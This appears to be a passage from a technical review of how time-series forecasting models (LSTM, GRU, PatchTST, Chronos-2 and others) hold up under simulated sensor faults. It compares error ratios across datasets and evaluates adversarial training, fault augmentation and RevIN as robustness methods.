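TimesFM and Chronos do somewhat worse than repeating the last value. Their MSE is about 26 and 28 percent higher, respectively, which makes their RMSE about 12 to 13 percent higher, possibly because they continue the false new slope as well as the false new level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models depend on patterns learned in pretraining, such as smoothness and regular cycles, and cannot recover when a fault breaks them.

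A forecaster that always output the training mean would have a perfect ratio of 1, because no fault could change its forecast, but its clean MSE would be about 1. The LSTM is more accurate than that, with a clean MSE of 0.733, but clearly less accurate than N-BEATS or PatchTST.

Zhao and colleagues explain the LSTM result by the smoothing effect of its hidden state, the memory that it carries from step to step. A more specific explanation, which is an inference and not something they tested, is that this state has a fixed range. Each of its values passes through functions that cannot leave the interval from −1 to 1. If the final layer is linear, with weights wⱼ and bias b, every forecast satisfies

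|ŷ − b| ≤ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

however extreme the input is. The weights come from training on ordinary data, so an input 24 standard deviations out is unlikely to produce a forecast nearly as far away. A linear model has no such limit, and neither does a network that restores the window's own level at the end.

The same limit would be harmful after a real change of that size. If the load stayed 10 standard deviations above its old level, an LSTM trained on the old data could not follow it, while repeating the last value would be correct almost immediately. Scoring the same inputs again, against futures in which the change lasts, would show how much of the ranking reflects robustness and how much reflects an inability to follow lasting changes. Much of the ranking would probably reverse.

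The results also cover only one way of training. Except for the foundation models, Zhao and colleagues trained all the deep models with squared error, a shared learning rate and at most 10 epochs. They did not test whether MAE training, RobustTSF, Co-TSFA or selective learning would reduce the damage.

### Sensor faults of documented kinds

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* takes its eight faults from studies of real sensors and industrial data systems. It excludes changes in the process itself and cascading faults when scoring them fairly would require knowing how they would have changed future values. This excludes much of Modes III and IV.

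The faults are also far smaller. On scaled data, the strongest settings are:

| Fault | Strongest setting |
|---|---|
| drift | a constant offset of 0.75 |
| attenuation | readings shrink to 25 percent of their scaled value |
| noise | random errors with standard deviation 1 |
| spike | one reading 7.5 too high |
| time stretch | half of the window plays back at one fifth of its speed |
| time compression | half of the window plays back at ten times its speed |
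| stuck sensor | a series repeats one value for up to the whole window |
| missing data | all series repeat their last values for up to half of the window |

The program draws the severity at random between zero and these limits. For all faults except missing data, a higher severity also affects more series, up to half of them. The score for each fault is the MSE on faulty inputs divided by the MSE on clean inputs, and a model's overall score is its worst ratio over the eight faults.

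The models receive 96 hours of input. They forecast one series for the next 6 hours on the air-quality and wind-turbine records, and every series for the next 96 hours on ETTh1 and Traffic. The table gives the clean MSE, the MSE under the model's worst fault and, in brackets, the ratio of the two. The seasonal rule repeats the last value on the first two datasets and the last day on the other two. Chronos-2 is a newer foundation model than the Chronos in TS-Fault.

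| Model | Air quality | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal rule | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
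| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

No model's error doubles, whereas TS-Fault reports error ratios of several hundred. The difference probably comes mostly from the size of the faults, because both benchmarks include stuck and drifting sensors.

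The GRU's ratio is again good on three of the four datasets, but its advantage is less clear. On ETTh1 it has the lowest ratio, but its error under its worst fault is higher than that of DLinear, ModernTCN or PatchTST. On Traffic its ratio is higher than DLinear's. The GRU's hidden state is bounded, which protects against readings far outside the normal range, but most of these faults stay within that range.

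Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under faults somewhat better here than in TS-Fault, but not reliably. On Traffic, PatchTST has the lowest clean error, but ModernTCN is slightly more accurate under its worst fault. When mild faults are more common in the test, PatchTST is again the most accurate.

### How fragile is Chronos-2?

Chronos-2 has the highest ratio on ETTh1 and Traffic, which agrees with the results for foundation models in TS-Fault. It has the second-lowest ratio of the seven models on the air-quality and wind-turbine records, but its clean forecasts there are only about as good as repeating the last value, so it has little accuracy to lose.

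An additional experiment on ETTh1 suggests that how models rank in robustness depends on the forecast target. When the models forecast all seven series 96 hours ahead, the foundation model Chronos-2 is the most fragile, with a ratio of 1.45 under its worst fault, a stuck sensor. When they forecast only the oil temperature from the same inputs and over the same horizon, its worst fault is attenuation. Its ratio rises to 1.69, but only the GRU has a lower one, at 1.40.

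Easy tasks can have high ratios because their clean error is low. In this experiment, the clean MSE for the oil temperature 6 hours ahead is only about 0.02, and every model's ratio is between 5.6 and 7.5. The GRU has the lowest ratio, 5.6, but its error under its worst fault (0.122) is higher than that of Chronos-2 (0.112).

These tests fill gaps with the last valid reading without marking the filled values as missing. A model that accepts a marker for missing readings might do better when data is lost. The marker would not help with a stuck sensor unless a separate check detected the fault, because the sensor still reports plausible values.

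### Robustness methods under sensor faults

The benchmark also compares several ways of making the trained models more robust. One is RevIN, and two others train the network on disturbed inputs:

- Adversarial training searches, for each training batch, for a small change to the inputs that greatly increases the loss, and trains the network on the changed inputs.
- Fault augmentation trains on seven artificial faults that are similar to the eight test faults but not the same.

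The table gives the average change in the worst ratio and, after the slash, in the MSE under the worst fault. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Data | Adversarial training | Fault augmentation | RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | −0.136 / −0.038 | −0.039 / −0.007 | +0.053 / +0.025 |
| Wind turbine | −0.059 / −0.026 | −0.019 / −0.008 | +0.110 / +0.037 |
| ETTh1 | 0.000 / −0.005 | −0.001 / +0.002 | +0.124 / +0.010 |
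| Traffic | +0.023 / −0.016 | −0.025 / −0.026 | +0.267 / +0.071 |

Adversarial training helps most on the air-quality and wind-turbine records, where noise is often the worst fault. Its largest gain is for DLinear on air quality, where the ratio falls from 1.63 to 1.29. A linear model with weights aₖ shows why adversarial training helps against noise. If each input can change by at most ε, the forecast can change by at most ε · Σₖ |aₖ|, so training against the worst change favours small weights. Smaller weights also reduce the effect of independent noise with variance σ², which adds σ² · Σₖ aₖ² to the expected squared error.

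Fault augmentation has smaller and less consistent effects. On the air-quality and wind-turbine records, its average effect on the ratio changes sign between random seeds. The improvement on Traffic is consistent across seeds, but in the main run it comes mostly from PatchTST, whose ratio falls from 1.68 to 1.50. The ratio rises for the GRU and for TSMixer, a multilayer perceptron.

Changing only the loss does not protect a network against faulty inputs here either. An adaptive robust loss, which has adjustable sensitivity to large errors, raised the worst ratio on the wind-turbine data by an average of 0.144.

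RevIN makes the average ratio and the average error under the worst fault higher on every dataset and with every seed, although it lowers the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic. The GRU shows the trade-off most clearly:

| Data | GRU, worst ratio without → with RevIN | GRU, MSE under worst fault without → with RevIN |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 1.25 → 1.49 | 0.352 → 0.449 |
| Wind turbine | 1.06 → 1.45 | 0.368 → 0.501 |
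| ETTh1 | 1.06 → 1.27 | 0.707 → 0.667 |
| Traffic | 1.28 → 1.53 | 0.932 → 0.977 |

Adding RevIN raises the GRU's worst ratio on all four datasets. This fits the idea that recurrent networks resist faults partly because nothing adds a faulty window's level back to their forecasts. On ETTh1, however, RevIN improves the GRU's accuracy on clean inputs so much that its error under the worst fault also falls, despite the higher ratio.
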